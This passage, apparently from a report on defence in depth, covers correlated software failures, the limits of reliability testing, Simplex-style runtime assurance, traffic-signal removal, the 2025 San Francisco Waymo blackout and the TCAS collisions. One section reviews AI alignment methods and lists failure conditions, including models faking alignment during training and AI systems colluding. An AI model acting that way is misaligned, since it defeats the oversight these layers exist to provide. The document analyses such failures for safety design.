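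Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Many pairs written in different languages, or by different companies' tools, failed on exactly the same inputs. The main cause was that many programs checked whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size by calculating the circle that passes through all three. If the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them.

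Ron and colleagues still consider the method useful. They took every group of three programs and counted how often a majority was wrong. Single programs averaged 387 failures per million inputs, and groups of three averaged 131. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have given an average of about 0.3 for groups of three. The worst single program failed 10,469 times per million inputs, and the worst group failed 419 times. A majority vote therefore protects well against one bad program, but much less well against a mistake that many programs share.

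These results matter for any design in which agents check one another. Dresner and Stone want one open protocol available to all makers, so different makers' cars would run programs written from the same specification. If a passage in it is difficult, several makers could misread it in the same way, and their cars would make the same mistake. That mistake would then count as agreement in Kang and colleagues' majority votes.

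### How long a test would have to be

An engineer can avoid these arguments by testing the system without the layer and showing that it is safe, but only when the acceptable failure rate is moderate. Two papers from 1993 explain why testing cannot show that a system is safe when the rate must be very low.

Littlewood and Strigini consider a system that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, and an observer with no other reason to trust or distrust it. The chance that it will run for a further *t* hours without failing is then

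*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours and a 10% chance of another 9,000. An even chance of another billion failure-free hours requires having already observed a billion.

A target of one dangerous failure per billion hours is reasonable. In a city with 1,000 junctions, it would mean about one dangerous failure every 114 years, and airliner designers work to a similar figure for catastrophic failures. But a billion hours of testing would take about 114,000 years at a single junction, or 114 years at all 1,000 together. The junctions would also have to run the same software throughout. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a fault worse than the old one, so an engineer can't simply carry over the test record after a change.

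Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reach the same conclusion for a flight computer that is allowed to fail with a probability of one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure is ten billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait 1,141,550 years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard for safety-related electronics, *IEC 61508*, also recognises that tests can hardly demonstrate such low failure rates.

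Simulations can run faster than real time, and large computers can simulate many junctions at once. Butler and Finelli accept that faster testing can reach these targets for a system that receives an input only about once a day and takes a tenth of a second to test on each one, but a junction receives many inputs every second. Its simulator would also have to produce rare situations about as often as the street does, including ones its designers had not thought of. If it models only perfect brakes, for example, even a billion simulated hours provide no evidence about bad ones.

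A city that has removed the traffic lights at ten junctions without trouble might feel more confident about the eleventh. Another of Littlewood and Strigini's formulas gives an expected success rate of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *n* successes in *n* attempts. After ten successes the rate is 11/12, which leaves a one-in-12 chance of trouble at the next junction. The formula assumes that the junctions are alike, which is doubtful given Levin and colleagues' results for main roads and side streets.

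The fact that a safeguard has never had to act proves equally little. If a conflict monitor has not tripped for a year, the controller has an even chance of going another year without producing a conflict, and the monitor is there to guard against much rarer failures than that.

### Why layers make a target easier to check

Two independent safety layers can make a very low failure rate testable. Suppose a controller shows a dangerous signal once in 100,000 hours, and a monitor misses one such signal in 10,000. If these failures are independent, a dangerous signal reaches the street once in a billion hours. Technicians could run 100 controllers for six weeks to accumulate 100,000 hours, and test monitors on a bench with 10,000 simulated dangerous signals. If the city removes the monitor, the controller has to meet the billion-hour target alone, and accumulating a billion hours on 100 controllers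 would take more than a thousand years.

This advantage depends on independence, which testing can't establish at such low failure rates. Butler and Finelli imagine three versions of a program that each fail once in 10,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together about three times in 100 million hours. If they actually failed together once in 100,000 hours, a year-long test would still have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. Engineers who took that result as proof of independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of about 300.

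Experiments at these levels can only disprove independence, so the case for it has to come from how engineers build the layers. Butler and Finelli find the assumption of independence reasonable for random hardware faults in devices with separate enclosures and power supplies and no electrical connection, but they do not accept it for design mistakes. This favours a second layer that works on a different principle and is simple enough for someone to check completely, as with a conflict monitor's diode card.

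### When a safeguard makes things worse

Some researchers doubt that adding layers always makes a system safer. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems that leave little time to recover and whose parts interact in unexpected ways. He also argued that safety devices can add to these interactions. In 1966, for example, a metal plate added to the Fermi reactor near Detroit as a safety feature came loose and blocked the coolant, melting some of the fuel.

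In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of accidents involving American nuclear weapons, the political scientist Scott Sagan developed the argument that backups can make a system less safe. They can hide faults, because a system with a broken part keeps working and nobody repairs it. They can also make people careless, or encourage managers to run the system harder because it seems safer. Knight and Leveson point out that redundant hardware can also be less reliable because it has more components that can fail.

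These objections are correct as far as they go, and arithmetic shows when they justify removal. Suppose *d* dangerous situations arise each year, the layer lets through a share *m* of them (its miss rate), and the layer itself causes *s* accidents a year. There are then *dm* + *s* accidents a year with the layer and *d* without it. If nothing else changes, removal makes people safer only if *s* is greater than *d*(1 − *m*), the number of accidents the layer prevents.

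Carelessness increases *d*. If a layer misses 5% of dangerous situations, people would have to become careless enough to create 20 times as many before the layer did net harm. If it misses half, twice as many would be enough. The objection is therefore strongest against a weak layer that people believe is strong. An AI judge that approves nearly everything could be such a layer if managers stopped reading orders because of it. Removing the judge would be justified, provided the managers went back to reading the orders.

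When a safety layer causes harm because it is complex or hides faults, a simpler and more visible layer is usually the better answer. A conflict monitor that silently corrected traffic lights would let a faulty controller stay in service for months. Actual monitors make the lights flash, which reveals the fault. Knight and Leveson describe a similar arrangement on Swedish railways around Gothenburg, where two programs calculated the signals and any disagreement turned them red. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler of NASA argue that engineers can analyse reliability accurately only if few components interact, and only in simple ways.

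Perrow's argument is hard to use in favour of signal-free intersections, because replacing a junction's lights with coordination makes it more prone to accidents by both of his criteria. Each crossing then depends on a continuous exchange of messages, and the junction loses the gaps between conflicting streams of traffic that give people and machines time to recover.

### A simple controller that can overrule a complex one

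Runtime assurance offers a way to use a complex program without having to trust it. A small program that engineers can verify watches the complex one and takes over when necessary. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, pioneered the idea as the Simplex architecture:

1. The complex controller proposes an action.
2. The simple controller checks whether the system would stay in a region from which it can still reach safety.
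3. If so, the complex controller's action goes ahead.
4. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over with an action that engineers have already proved safe.

The proof doesn't need to cover the complex controller, which can be a neural network that nobody fully understands. It depends on a sound check, a safe action that is always available, and working parts such as brakes. The drawback is that the system can be too cautious, because a simple controller often can't distinguish a real danger from a harmless situation that looks similar.

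*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, including Sha, 2026) studies how much information the two controllers can share to reduce this caution without losing the guarantee. It starts from an earlier design in which a neural network drives a car and a separate program looks for obstacles with lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The program uses geometry to establish which obstacles it is certain to detect, based on their height and distance. That gives a speed below which the car can always stop in time. But the program has no information about lanes, so it may brake hard for something parked beside the car's path.

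The safety program can safely report an obstacle to the neural network and request a new plan, because it also checks the new plan and overrides it if necessary. In a simulation, cars completed 29 of 39 runs this way, where the safety program could otherwise only have stopped them.

Bansal and colleagues decide what the safety program may use from the network by tracing what each function depends on. The safety program is meant to catch obstacles that the network misses, so it may not use anything that the network's obstacle detector also relies on, because one bad input could then mislead both. It may use the network's lane detection, since lane detection and obstacle detection don't feed into each other. They exclude anything calculated after obstacle detection because it would create loops that their analysis can't handle.

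They tested this in a driving simulator by making the network ignore an obstacle, with ten runs per case. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the network alone crashed every time, and both versions of the safety program stopped the car every time. When the obstacle was in the next lane, the earlier version completed only one run in ten because it braked unnecessarily. The version with lane information completed seven, and no car hit anything.

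The guarantee holds only if lane detection is correct. This condition adds risk when lane and obstacle detection fail together, according to Bansal and colleagues' own formulas, even though they argue that nothing is lost because a car that misjudges its lane is in danger anyway and the earlier design offered no guarantee in that case either. For example, suppose a lane error alone leads to an accident 20% of the time, a missed obstacle does so half the time, and a lane error misleads the safety program half the time. If both detectors fail, the chance of an accident is 20% with the earlier design, 40% with shared lane information and 60% with no safety program.

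This double failure is more likely than it may appear, because their definition of independence requires only that neither detector feeds into the other. The two may still share sensors and, in the tested car, a neural network, so a dirty camera could disable both at once. The beta factor measures this kind of overlap, but the proof does not cover it.

The work also assumes that sensors never fail and that obstacles stand still. Bansal and colleagues describe crossing traffic as an open problem, so nobody could yet use their guarantee at a signal-free junction. Their rule about sharing is still useful there. A safety layer that checks an intersection manager must not rely on the positions cars report, because the manager bases its grants on the same reports. It has to measure the positions itself, as R2IM's cameras do, and, unlike R2IM, it should also be able to stop traffic without the manager.

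### Do methods for aligning AI fail together?

AI developers use the same reasoning. OpenAI lists defence in depth among its safety principles, and Google DeepMind appeals to it in its plans against misuse. Dung and Mai ask whether the layers are different enough for defence in depth to work. They look at alignment methods, which are ways of training or building an AI system so that it does not cause harm.

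They take seven methods and seven conditions under which a method might fail, and judge by argument which conditions affect which method. The conditions are:

- Developers are unwilling to pay what the method costs, in money or performance.
- AI abilities become extreme or improve in sudden jumps.
- Models learn early in training to pretend that they are aligned.
- Several AI systems collude.
- Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly.
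- Checking an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- A model that behaves well in training behaves dangerously in new situations.

| Method | How it works | Conditions that defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the ones they prefer | 5 |
| AI feedback | A model does the rating, following written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
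| Debate | Two models argue before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Developers alter patterns inside the model linked to traits such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | A proposed system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits tasks among weaker models, whose combined work trains a stronger one | 2 |

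The three methods at the top are cheap and fit the way companies already train models, but they share nearly all their weaknesses. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on them alone carries high risk. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of these weaknesses but would be expensive, so competing companies are unlikely to adopt them. Debate and representation engineering complement each other well because both fail only when a model behaves dangerously in new situations, a condition under which every other method except Scientist AI also fails.

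Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and its details are unreliable. For instance, their table lists iterated amplification as not prone to early deception or collusion, but their text says it may be prone to both. Two methods could also both be vulnerable to deception but miss different deceptions, so a shared vulnerability doesn't show that they would fail together, and the table can't supply a value for β. Researchers have begun to measure overlapping failures directly in the safeguards around AI agents.

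The paper's most useful advice is to prefer a method that fails differently from the others, even if it fails more often. Using the earlier figures, suppose a company's buying agent proposes a harmful order once in 1,000 times. An AI judge built on a similar model generally misses one harmful order in 1,000, but it would also make 5% of the agent's mistakes. Out of a million orders, about 51 harmful ones get through. A crude spending limit that misses one harmful order in 100, for reasons unrelated to the agent's mistakes, lets through ten.

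## Roads where signals were removed or stopped working

Some traffic signals probably cause more accidents than they prevent. Drivers speed up to beat a red light or brake hard for one, and a quiet junction may have few collisions for the light to prevent. Cities have been removing such signals for decades, and power cuts have switched off others without warning. Machines did not negotiate who crossed first in any of the cases below, so these cases are only indirect evidence about coordination between machines.

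### Stop signs in Philadelphia

In 1977 a state ruling disallowed signals at junctions with little traffic. Philadelphia then removed 462 signals and replaced nearly all of them with all-way stop signs, according to *For a More Walkable City, Replace Signals with All-Way Stops* (Speck, 2018). At an all-way stop, every driver halts and then crosses roughly in order of arrival.

Persaud, Hauer and colleagues (1997), in *Crash Reductions Related to Traffic Signal Removal in Philadelphia*, studied nearly 200 converted junctions, all between one-way streets. Simply comparing crashes before and after could have misled them, because crash counts vary by chance. A junction that has had an unusually bad year will probably have a better one next, whatever the city does. Persaud and colleagues allowed for this in three steps:

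1. From a comparison group of one-way junctions with signals, they worked out how many crashes are normal for a given amount of traffic.
2. They combined this norm with the converted junctions' own records to estimate how many crashes those junctions would have had if the signals had stayed.
3. They compared the estimate with the number of crashes after the conversion.

The second step is called empirical Bayes. In its usual form it is a weighted average:

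expected crashes = *w* × norm for similar junctions + (1 − *w*) × the junction's own record,

where *w* is between 0 and 1. Suppose the norm is two crashes a year, the junction had four, and *w* is one half. The method then expects three. If the junction has three crashes in its first year with stop signs, a simple comparison would credit the signs with a 25% reduction, and empirical Bayes would credit them with none.

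Crashes fell by about 24% with this method. *Signalized Intersections*, a 2013 guide from the US highway agency, gives reductions of 25% for right-angle collisions, 17% for pedestrian collisions, and 46% for pedestrian collisions at night.

The estimate is uncertain. CMF Clearinghouse's *CMF / CRF Details*, an entry in an American database of road-safety results, gives a standard error of 10 percentage points for crashes between crossing or turning vehicles, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 44%. The database also gives an adjusted error of 14 points, which would put no reduction just within the plausible range. That adjustment may be too large, because the entry wrongly describes the study as a simple before-and-after comparison.

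Speck, a city planner who campaigns for walkable streets, calls the data "too conclusive to ignore" and cites a 62.5% fall in crashes with severe injuries. Severe crashes are a small share of the total, so that figure must be based on far fewer cases than the 24% figure. The study supports the weaker claim that removing the signals on these streets very probably did no harm and may have prevented many crashes.

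These were also easy junctions. The result applies to one-lane, one-way streets and excludes major roads. Where two one-way streets cross, drivers can make four movements instead of the usual twelve, and nobody turns left across oncoming traffic.

Philadelphia replaced signals with all-way stop signs, which are also legible, external and independent. A stop sign needs no conflict monitor because it has no lamps to show the wrong colour, and it works in a power cut. The study is therefore evidence for a simpler safeguard, but provides little evidence about having none. VanMiddlesworth and colleagues' protocol for quiet junctions uses some of the all-way stop's rules about who goes first, but it lets cars cross without stopping. Low speed probably accounts for much of the safety gain in Philadelphia, so we can't assume the same gain for cars that keep moving.

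### The replacement matters

Results from other cities were mixed. The Federal Highway Administration's *Criteria for Removing Traffic Signals* (1980) drew on records from 31 cities, counties and states.

| Urban junctions | Number | Crashes per junction a year, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal replaced by all-way stop | 26 | 1.70 | 0.68 |
| Signal replaced by stop signs on the side street only | 191 | 2.46 | 2.38 |
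| Poor view of crossing traffic from the side street | 15 | 2.03 | 4.85 |

Where stop signs on the side street alone replaced signals, right-angle collisions rose by 51% and rear-end collisions fell by 49%, and the two changes roughly cancelled out. But crashes more than doubled at junctions where drivers on the side street couldn't see far enough. The signals there had been compensating for poor visibility, and a city that looked only at the average across all 191 junctions would have missed this.

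The researchers made no correction like Persaud's. Junctions with few crashes before removal tended to have more afterwards, and those with many tended to have fewer, which is what chance alone would produce. The researchers recommended removing signals at quiet junctions with at least two crashes a year. A city that followed this advice would see crashes fall at some of those junctions even if removal made no difference. The averages also leave out 42 junctions where an attempt to remove the signal failed. If any of those attempts failed because of crashes, the averages make removal look safer than it was.

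At a quiet junction with a clear view, a city could apparently get most of the time saving from coordination by using stop signs instead. The Federal Highway Administration study calculated that replacing an unjustified signal with stop signs on the side street saves about 10 seconds per vehicle, averaged over both roads. In Dresner and Stone's light-traffic tests, reservations saved between five and six seconds. The two figures come from different roads and methods, and neither was measured on a street. Coordination has more to offer at busy junctions, which the removal studies hardly cover.

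### Shared streets in Drachten and Britain

Hans Monderman, a Dutch traffic engineer, wanted to remove signs as well as signals. He thought that signals, signs and kerbs encourage drivers to rely on their right of way, and that without them drivers slow down and watch other people. Designers call streets without these features shared space. *Shared Space: Reconciling People, Places and Traffic* (2008), by Ben Hamilton-Baillie, a British designer who promoted such streets, summarises similar findings by the planner Allan Jacobs, who held that separating cars from pedestrians makes streets less safe.

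The best-known example is the Laweiplein, a junction in the Dutch town of Drachten that carried about 22,000 vehicles a day. In the early 2000s the town replaced the junction's traffic signals with an open square around a roundabout. The commonly quoted figures are 36 crashes in the four years before the change and two in the two years after, a fall from nine a year to one.

A drop that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the roundabout might explain it. According to *Signalized Intersections*, replacing signals with an ordinary roundabout substantially reduces collisions, injuries and delay. A roundabout also has its own legible rule, that drivers entering give way to those already on it. Nobody can tell from one junction how much of the improvement came from the roundabout and how much from Monderman's idea.

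Many of the early reports came from supporters. The province of Fryslân led the European project that developed shared space, and the province's *Shared Space Final Evaluation and Results* (2008) links lower speeds with more efficient transport. But Fietsverkeer, a Dutch cycling magazine, reported a warning from Rob Methorst, a safety specialist at the transport ministry, that shared space could turn out badly for children, older people, pedestrians, cyclists and disabled people. The Dutch road-safety institute wanted more research before it took a position. A 2007 critique, *Shared Space: Safe or Dangerous?*, praised the look of the new streets but concluded that the compromise with car traffic left pedestrians and cyclists worse off.

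A student thesis by Kristian Faber supports the same conclusion. It found that people living near the Laweiplein and a shared street in Haren felt less safe there than in traffic generally. Only pedestrians changed their behaviour according to how safe they felt, and Faber credited them with the improvement in safety. Crashes could therefore have fallen partly because the people most at risk took more care or stayed away, and crash counts alone can't be used to separate this from better driving.

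In July 2018 the British government asked local councils to pause shared-space schemes with a level surface, where no kerb separates road from pavement, while it reviewed its guidance. It was responding mainly to concerns from disabled people, especially blind pedestrians, who can't negotiate with drivers by eye contact. The request was not based on a finding that crashes had risen, so it is better evidence about who can use such streets than about how many people are injured on them.

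Drachten shows that people can sort out a fairly busy junction without signals. They do it at low speed, by watching one another, and any sighted person can take part. Radio negotiation between cars lacks both the low speed and the visible cues. Dresner and Stone simulated cars crossing at up to 90 kilometres an hour on permissions that nobody at the kerb could see. If a car is empty, a pedestrian also has no driver to make eye contact with.

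### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E electrical substation blacked out about a third of San Francisco. At one point 130,000 customers had no power, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic signals went dark across the city, where Alphabet's Waymo runs a large fleet of driverless taxis.

Waymo's cars already treated dark signals as four-way stops, as human drivers should, but sometimes requested confirmation from a remote employee that it was safe to go. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, testified that the cars coped at first, The Voice of San Francisco reported. By evening they were reaching many more dark junctions and sending more requests, and the remote staff fell behind. Cars stood in junctions and traffic lanes while they waited for an answer.

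Waymo eventually suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small and had not yet adapted them to the fleet's current size.

City officials gave more detail at a hearing on 2 March 2026. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reported nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. Other accounts described these as more than 1,500 stalled cars, which is harder to believe because Waymo had only about 3,000 cars nationwide and one car could easily have stalled several times.

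SFCTA, the city's transport agency, summarised the harm in *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that a dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold on Waymo's phone line for emergency crews. In KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, the head of the city's emergency department said her dispatchers had called the line 31 times.

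### How one fire disabled several layers

The power cut was a common-cause failure, disrupting several safety layers that might each have coped with a single broken signal. It switched off the signals, and so many cars then requested help that the remote staff could not keep up. According to Waymo, the surge in requests also slowed its answers to the emergency line, so stalled cars became harder to report as well as to move.

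Waits in a queue like this grow quickly once requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. Suppose remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute. If 18 arrive each minute, most cars wait only briefly. If 25 arrive, the queue grows by five a minute, so after an hour 300 cars are waiting and the latest will wait 15 minutes. KQED reported that Waymo had 70 remote operators, about one for every 43 cars, although the transport agency lists this ratio among the details Waymo declined to disclose at the hearing.

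Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who studies automated vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". That seems right about the cause, but the cars' design made them depend on those operations. Bryant Walker Smith argued in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a vehicle may not deserve to be classed as fully capable of driving itself if it pauses in a live lane to wait for help where a human driver would not.

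Smith, a scholar of automated-driving law, also noticed Waymo cars blocking other Waymo cars. A car that has received an answer from staff still can't move if the car in front is waiting for one, so staff would have to answer the cars in the right order. That is difficult if the system treats every car separately.

This part of the episode gives supporters of coordination their strongest argument. With a shared protocol, the taxis could have worked out which should go first and which should back out of the way, without a remote employee. But most of the traffic was human drivers without radios, and the taxis could not have used the protocol with them. The power cut tested automated cars that each followed a human rule on their own, so we can't tell from it how well coordinating cars would have done.

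Smith also speculated about what would have happened if the power cut had taken down the mobile networks. Waymo described delayed answers and a backlog, so its communication links were probably working at least in part. An earthquake could cut power and communications together. Koopman said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake.

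### Waymo's remedy

Waymo now alerts its cars to regional power cuts. Jain told the hearing that when the cars then reach a dark signal, "they don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". The company also says it has improved staffing for large incidents and now ranks problems by urgency. Since July 2026, a 2024 state law has required that emergency crews be able to reach a human operator within 30 seconds.

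Waymo responded by removing a safety layer, the human check, in the situation that had prompted most of the requests. There is a good argument for removing it. A check that arrives fifteen minutes late protects nobody, and this one had delayed an ambulance. The cars also keep their own sensors and the four-way-stop rule, which other drivers know.

The 7,000 crossings are weak evidence that the cars don't need the human check, though. In the 1980 federal study, urban junctions averaged about 2.5 crashes a year before losing their signals. If such a junction carries 10,000 vehicles on a weekday, and each crash involves two of them, a vehicle crashes about once in 650,000 crossings. Cars that crashed 20 times as often would still have about a four-in-five chance of completing 7,000 crossings without a crash. Some of the 7,000 crossings presumably also included the human check. It would help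 to know how often remote staff told a car to wait when it would otherwise have driven into danger, but Waymo did not report this in its account.

Events in 2026 have not tested the remedy, since none of the incidents below involved a district full of dark signals. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after the Independence Day fireworks, and some ran out of charge. KQED reported that the mayor wrote to the state about the disruption, but in August California gave final approval for the company to expand across the Bay Area and beyond (Maxwell, 2026, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*). In November the state ordered Waymo off its freeways, which the company linked to encounters with construction zones (KTVU, 2026, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on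 California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*).

That same month several cars got stuck on flooded streets, and Waymo paused its San Francisco service (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). With more storms forecast, it stopped all service in the city from 4 am on 23 November, this time in advance and indefinitely (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*). Withdrawing the fleet is a sensible precaution against a forecast storm, but an operator can't do it ahead of a substation fire, which happens without warning.

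### The same power cut in a city without signals

A city that had replaced its signals with intersection managers could not take its fleet of autonomous cars off the road, because they would be nearly all of its traffic. If a power failure shut down the managers, every car in the affected districts would stop at the next junction and wait for confirmation. Stationary vehicles would fill the streets, as they did in San Francisco, but there would be no human drivers working their way through.

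Batteries at each junction would delay this, and cars could negotiate directly with one another if their radios still worked, but the equipment for either remedy may fail in a long emergency. The drivers who got through San Francisco's dark junctions needed no extra equipment because they could see that the lights were out and already knew the rule for that case. A city that removed its signals could keep a similar fallback by leaving a stop sign on every approach and having cars obey it whenever they receive no answer.

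## Aircraft, railways and stock markets

Airliners have negotiated with one another since the 1990s, although cars do not yet do so on public roads. Some railways have replaced signals beside the track with radio messages to the driver's cab, and stock markets let programs trade with one another faster than any person can follow. Investigators in all three fields have worked out in detail what happened when a safety layer failed.

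### How two aircraft choose opposite manoeuvres

Air traffic controllers use radar and radio to keep aircraft apart. As a last resort, airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which needs no equipment on the ground. The United States began requiring it on airliners with more than 30 seats at the end of 1993, and European states followed in 2000. Much of what follows comes from BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German accident investigators' account of a collision in 2002.

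1. TCAS sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude. It calculates their distance from the time a reply takes and their direction from its antenna.
2. Every second, it recalculates how long remains until the closest approach. At cruising height, it gives a traffic advisory 48 seconds before that point. The pilots look for the other aircraft but should not manoeuvre yet.
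3. At 35 seconds, if the aircraft would still pass too close, TCAS chooses a climb or a descent. It avoids making the two aircraft cross each other's altitude, so the higher one normally climbs.
4. It sends its choice to the other aircraft, whose TCAS then has to choose the opposite. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, the one with the higher transponder address changes.
5. The pilots hear a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb". They should respond within five seconds and climb or descend at 1,500 feet a minute.

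VanMiddlesworth and colleagues' protocol for quiet junctions similarly breaks ties by vehicle identification number. But cars in that protocol negotiate every crossing, while two aircraft use TCAS to make a single choice between two options, and only after the controllers' separation has broken down.

TCAS is independent of air traffic control but not of the other aircraft, because it relies on the altitude that the other aircraft's transponder reports. An airliner carries only one TCAS unit and is allowed to keep flying for up to ten days if that unit breaks. That would be hard to defend if TCAS were the main protection against collisions.

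### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing cargo aircraft with two pilots were approaching the same point near Überlingen in southern Germany, both at about 36,000 feet. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft.

| Seconds before collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS gives both crews a traffic advisory |
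| 43 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; both begin to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev and places the Boeing on its right, when it is on the left |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report a "TCAS descent", which the controller does not hear |
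| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |

All 71 people died. A copilot who had no official duties on the Tupolev's flight twice pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The first time, the pilot in command answered, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller.

Based on the recorded heights, either instruction alone would have prevented the collision. If the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. If the Tupolev had stayed level, the Boeing would have passed roughly 700 feet below it, even at the initial descent rate given by TCAS. The aircraft collided because the crews followed instructions from different sources, and both instructions were to descend.

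TCAS can reverse its advisories if a crew does the opposite. The version on these aircraft could do so only once they were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The two aircraft never met this condition because they were descending almost level with each other. A later version can reverse its advisories in that situation too.

The case supports those who would trust machines to coordinate. TCAS had current data and chose compatible manoeuvres, although the aircraft were only about 50 feet apart in height. The controller's radar picture updated every 12 seconds, so he could not see until eight seconds before the collision that the Boeing had left its level. The BFU assumed that the Tupolev's crew would have obeyed TCAS if the controller had not already told them to descend.

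But the controller was working without most of his safeguards. His colleague had gone to rest, a practice that managers had tolerated for years, and he was handling two workstations and a late arrival at another airport. Technicians changing the system had turned off a visual conflict warning, which his screen did not indicate, and had disconnected the direct telephone lines. A controller in Karlsruhe received a warning of the conflict about two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to phone Zurich. If the descent instruction had come one minute earlier, it would have kept the required separation and TCAS would not have been triggered.

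### Who has priority

The international rules in force that night did not make clear which instruction took priority. One document from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) warned against manoeuvring opposite to an advisory, but another let pilots use their "best judgement". The Tupolev's manual prohibited opposite manoeuvres in one paragraph and described air traffic control as the most important protection in another. The Tupolev's crew had studied TCAS in a classroom but had not practised with it in a simulator.

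The same conflict had already arisen in Japan in January 2001, when two airliners narrowly missed each other. Albright (2012), in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, notes that American rules by then clearly gave TCAS priority. So the correct rule existed before Überlingen, but crews from different countries had not all learned it, and a coordinated manoeuvre works only if both crews follow it.

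In October 2002, BFU recommended requiring pilots to follow a resolution advisory whatever a controller tells them, unless doing so would be too dangerous. ICAO has since adopted that priority. Controllers already had orders not to redirect an aircraft once its crew had reported an advisory, but they relied on hearing the report by radio, and the Zurich controller missed it. BFU therefore also wanted TCAS to send its advisories automatically to controllers' screens.

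This rule takes authority away from people, but only for the short time an advisory lasts, and it did not make controllers less necessary. Under ICAO's rules, both before and after the accident, a country may not count collision-avoidance equipment when it decides whether an area needs air traffic services. Controllers must also separate aircraft as if none of them carried it. Both provisions stop an authority from using a good last layer as a reason to weaken the earlier ones, as a city would if it removed its traffic lights because cars can coordinate.

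Überlingen also qualifies the case for independent layers, because two independent layers that can both give orders can contradict each other. A conflict monitor avoids this by disconnecting the signal controller. TCAS cannot disconnect a human controller, so aviation needed a rule, known to every pilot, about which to obey.

### The Washington collision

On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) reports that US accident investigators found failures in airspace design, safety oversight and risk management. According to FLYING's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision*, they attributed the collision to a helicopter route too near a runway approach and to overreliance on visual separation,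 in which pilots keep clear of other aircraft by eye.

Visual separation is about as human-legible as a safety layer can be, and it failed. The helicopter's crew were wearing night-vision goggles and believed they could see the jet. A blocked radio transmission also kept them from hearing part of an instruction to pass behind the jet, according to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*.

The jet's collision avoidance system (TCAS) gave a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision but no instruction to climb or descend. Wagner (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, explains that TCAS withholds these instructions below 900 feet when an aircraft is descending, because its designers wanted to limit nuisance alerts near airports. The system worked as designed. The helicopter had no integrated traffic alerts.

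Wagner, who led the investigators' work on aircraft systems, also presented simulations of newer equipment. ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, uses the position an aircraft broadcasts as well as its transponder replies.

- The airliner version would have given the traffic advisory eight seconds earlier.
- Allowing that version to give resolution advisories down to 300 feet cut the risk of a near collision by more than 90%.
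- A helicopter version still in development cut the risk by more than half, even with the jet's TCAS unchanged.

These are large reductions, but Wagner gave no figure for the extra nuisance alerts that a lower limit would cause. The limit was set to reduce such alerts, and pilots who hear many false alarms may respond more slowly to a real one.

A receiver for position broadcasts also helps only if the other aircraft is sending them. The jet had no receiver, and AVBrief's *NTSB Final Report on DCA Collision Drops* reports that the helicopter's transmitter was not working. The investigators want every aircraft that must broadcast its position to carry a receiver too. They told Congress they could not support the ALERT Act as introduced, partly because it fell short of that requirement. The bill asked only for a study of whether lowering the height limit was feasible.

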